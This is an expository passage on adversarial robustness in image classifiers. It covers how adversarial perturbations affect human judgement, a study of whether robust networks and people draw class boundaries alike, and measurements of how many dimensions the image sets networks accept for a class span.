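Some attacks can mislead people on larger photographs too, especially when people have little time to look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues generated perturbations that fooled several networks, then briefly showed people the altered photographs. Most participants were less accurate on these than on the originals.

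To test whether the perturbations had just made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues added them upside down to other copies of the photographs. These copies were equally distorted, but the distortion no longer lined up with the object. Most participants did better on them than on the photographs with upright perturbations, so the pattern of the perturbation mattered as well as its size. People's accuracy generally recovered when they had enough time to look.

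Bartoldson and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that go further. Veerabadran and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations can influence people's judgements of higher-resolution images. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that people misjudged ImageNet photographs altered by L2 perturbations of a size researchers often describe as barely noticeable. In some cases, people misjudged them even with extra time. Because these were L2 attacks, the result does not show that people would be misled at L-infinity 4/255.

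Gaziv and colleagues also found that perturbations mislead people more easily if the attacked network is robust. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) describes the same effect in a labelling test with 10,000 attacked images. Attacks on an undefended network did not change the labels people gave, but attacks that made a defended network confident of a wrong answer did, because the altered images resembled the wrong class.

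The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' theory may explain this. A robust network relies on them less, so an attacker has to alter shapes and textures that people also use.

If this is right, the human ceiling depends on which network produced the test images. People can still recognise nearly every image after an attack on a weak network. As networks improve, people may also misclassify a growing share of the images that the networks still get wrong, as on CIFAR-10.

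Even perturbations made to fool ordinary networks can contain features that people recognize. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports an experiment in which people saw 200 perturbations without the photographs, with twelve people labelling each subset of 50. In one setting, they named the class of the original photograph 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

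Robust networks can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a change that matters. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits so that people would see a different digit while the network kept its old answer. Their most effective attack, which limited how many pixels could change, led at least 70 percent of the people to agree on a new label for 55 of 100 images. Networks that were more robust in the usual sense agreed with people less often on such images.

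Robust accuracy cannot detect this failure, because a network scores higher by keeping its answer everywhere within the radius, whether or not the object still looks the same. The risk is smaller for ImageNet at 4/255 than for digits with rewritten strokes, but it grows with the radius.

All of these experiments give people an advantage over networks. A white-box attacker can compute which change will hurt a particular network most, but nobody can do that for a human brain, so people only face attacks designed for something else. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because experimenters cannot target an individual. Human accuracy on images that fool a network is therefore an upper bound on human robustness, just as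 AutoAttack's score is for a network, and probably a much looser one.

### Images that divide robust networks

In that study, published in November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues asked whether robust networks and people draw the line between two classes in the same place. They generated pictures on which two robust networks gave opposite answers, and had people decide between them.

The four networks were a ResNet-101, a ViT-B/16, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, all trained by Liu and colleagues against perturbations of up to 4/255 and with AutoAttack scores of 42 to 62 percent. The pictures came from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. For each picture, Reznik and colleagues chose two networks, f and g, and two classes, A and B. They then searched for a picture x that minimised

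L(x) = −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

The loss is close to zero only if f is almost certain of A and g is almost certain of B. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If g instead gives B a probability of only 0.1, the loss rises to 2.41.

The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, 128 for the picture's general appearance and two for the mixture of classes, instead of altering pixels directly. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 settings per round for up to 500 rounds, moving towards the better ones. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. Restricting the search to the generator's output also avoided a problem in earlier work, where the pictures on which two robust networks disagreed often showed nothing people could recognise.

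The eight classes included golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship. The set contained 1,008 pictures, the three best for each combination of 56 ordered pairs of classes and six pairs of networks. Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 pictures, giving ten judgements per picture. They chose between the two classes with no time limit and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

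The table shows how often each network's prediction matched a person's choice, counting only the pictures designed to make that network and another disagree. The last column also takes confidence into account. Its values run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

| Network | Agreement with people, percent | Agreement weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3 | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8 | 0.148 |
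| Swin-L | 49.3 | 0.074 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6 | 0.021 |

Ten people saw each picture, and the majority choice of nine predicted the tenth person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Networks did no better on the pictures that all ten people classified the same way, agreeing with them 45.3 to 54.5 percent of the time. When confidence was included, only the two convolutional networks showed a statistically significant relationship, and it was weak.

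These scores are low partly because of how the pictures were selected. The two networks give opposite answers on every picture, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. The average over the four networks must therefore be 50 percent, as it is in the table. Any network, however good, will score lower on pictures selected because it disagrees with a rival than on ordinary photographs.

Even with this selection, one network could have matched people most of the time while the others scored well below 50 percent. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one network's predictions, with a realistic amount of variation, and that network scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent. With real participants, all four scores were close to 50 percent, so none of the four networks has boundaries much more like a person's than the others do.

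Networks that played no part in making the pictures give a fairer estimate of the gap between models and people. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on the pictures made with the other three, agreement rose to between 64.6 and 72.0 percent. They also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, which agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average. Two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time, 14 points more often (95 percent interval 11.9 to 16.0).

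Selection may still account for some of that gap. The pictures were chosen to be hard for robust networks, and the 17 networks resemble the four in training and often in architecture. Nobody had done a comparable search for pictures that people disagree about. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

Among the 17 networks, agreement with humans did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, clean accuracy or size. With so few networks, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have been significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. It included no ordinarily trained networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training moves a network's boundaries closer to human ones or further away.

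These results are compatible with the robustness scores, which cover only pictures within 4/255 of a real photograph. Adversarial training does not directly teach a network how to classify pictures further away. Reznik and colleagues' pictures are outside that range, but people still mostly agree on what they see in them.

### Do networks accept too many images?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look even further from real photographs, at the set of all possible images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They argue that this set is far too large. If the "cat" set fills almost the whole space of possible images, a photograph of a dog must be close to an image in that set, and a small perturbation will reach it.

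To explore the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90 percent. Repeating this many times produced a sample of images, whose spread they measured with the *participation ratio*:

dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the sample along its i-th principal direction. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and in no others, the result is 20. If almost all the variation lies in one direction, the result is close to 1.

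The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class had about 10. On ImageNet, the images that an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned to a class had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Most of the images the networks assigned to a class look like noise to a person.

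A simplified model shows why dimension should affect distance. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. If the set for a class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in a D-dimensional space, each direction in which it does not extend adds 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image:

average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + a term for the directions in which the set is too short to reach the image

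For CIFAR-10, a set with 20 dimensions would be at a squared distance of at least about 509. Salvatore and colleagues calculate that this squared distance falls to about 50 when the set extends in every direction.

They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets were further from random images. The most robust networks' sets had about 250 dimensions, still 25 times as many as real photographs. Among robust ImageNet networks with at least 70 percent clean accuracy, the number of dimensions also fell as robust accuracy rose, across nine classes. The study shows this trend in plots but doesn't give a correlation coefficient.

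Some of the generated images became recognisable as the number of dimensions fell. In a CIFAR-10 network with 71.07 percent robust accuracy, the sets for deer, dog and horse had 80 to 140 dimensions, and samples from them looked like those animals. In a network with 43.21 percent robust accuracy, the set for every class had more than 1,300 dimensions, and every sample looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become truly robust until these sets shrink to roughly human size. The correlation is consistent with that, but it does not show which change causes the other. Adversarial training might reduce the number of dimensions as a side effect of making networks robust. A stronger test would be to train a network to accept fewer kinds of image and check whether its robust accuracy rises.

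The 90 percent threshold also complicates the comparison. Ordinary networks often give real CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of 95 percent or more, while robust ones typically give 60 to 70 percent. The threshold therefore excludes most real photographs for a robust network, which could by itself make the robust network's set look smaller.

The figure for people is too low because it describes only photographs in a dataset. People also recognise a cat in a sketch, a cartoon or a very grainy picture, so the set of images they accept must have more than 10 or 20 dimensions. It probably has far fewer than 130,000, since people do not see cats in noise.

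Finally, the distances in the simplified model are much longer than the benchmark allows. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 length of at most 1.7. The model explains why high-dimensional sets are closer to everything, but not why they are close enough for an attack to succeed within the permitted radius. Salvatore and colleagues partly address this with measurements on ordinary networks, where the distances approach zero for the sets with the most dimensions.
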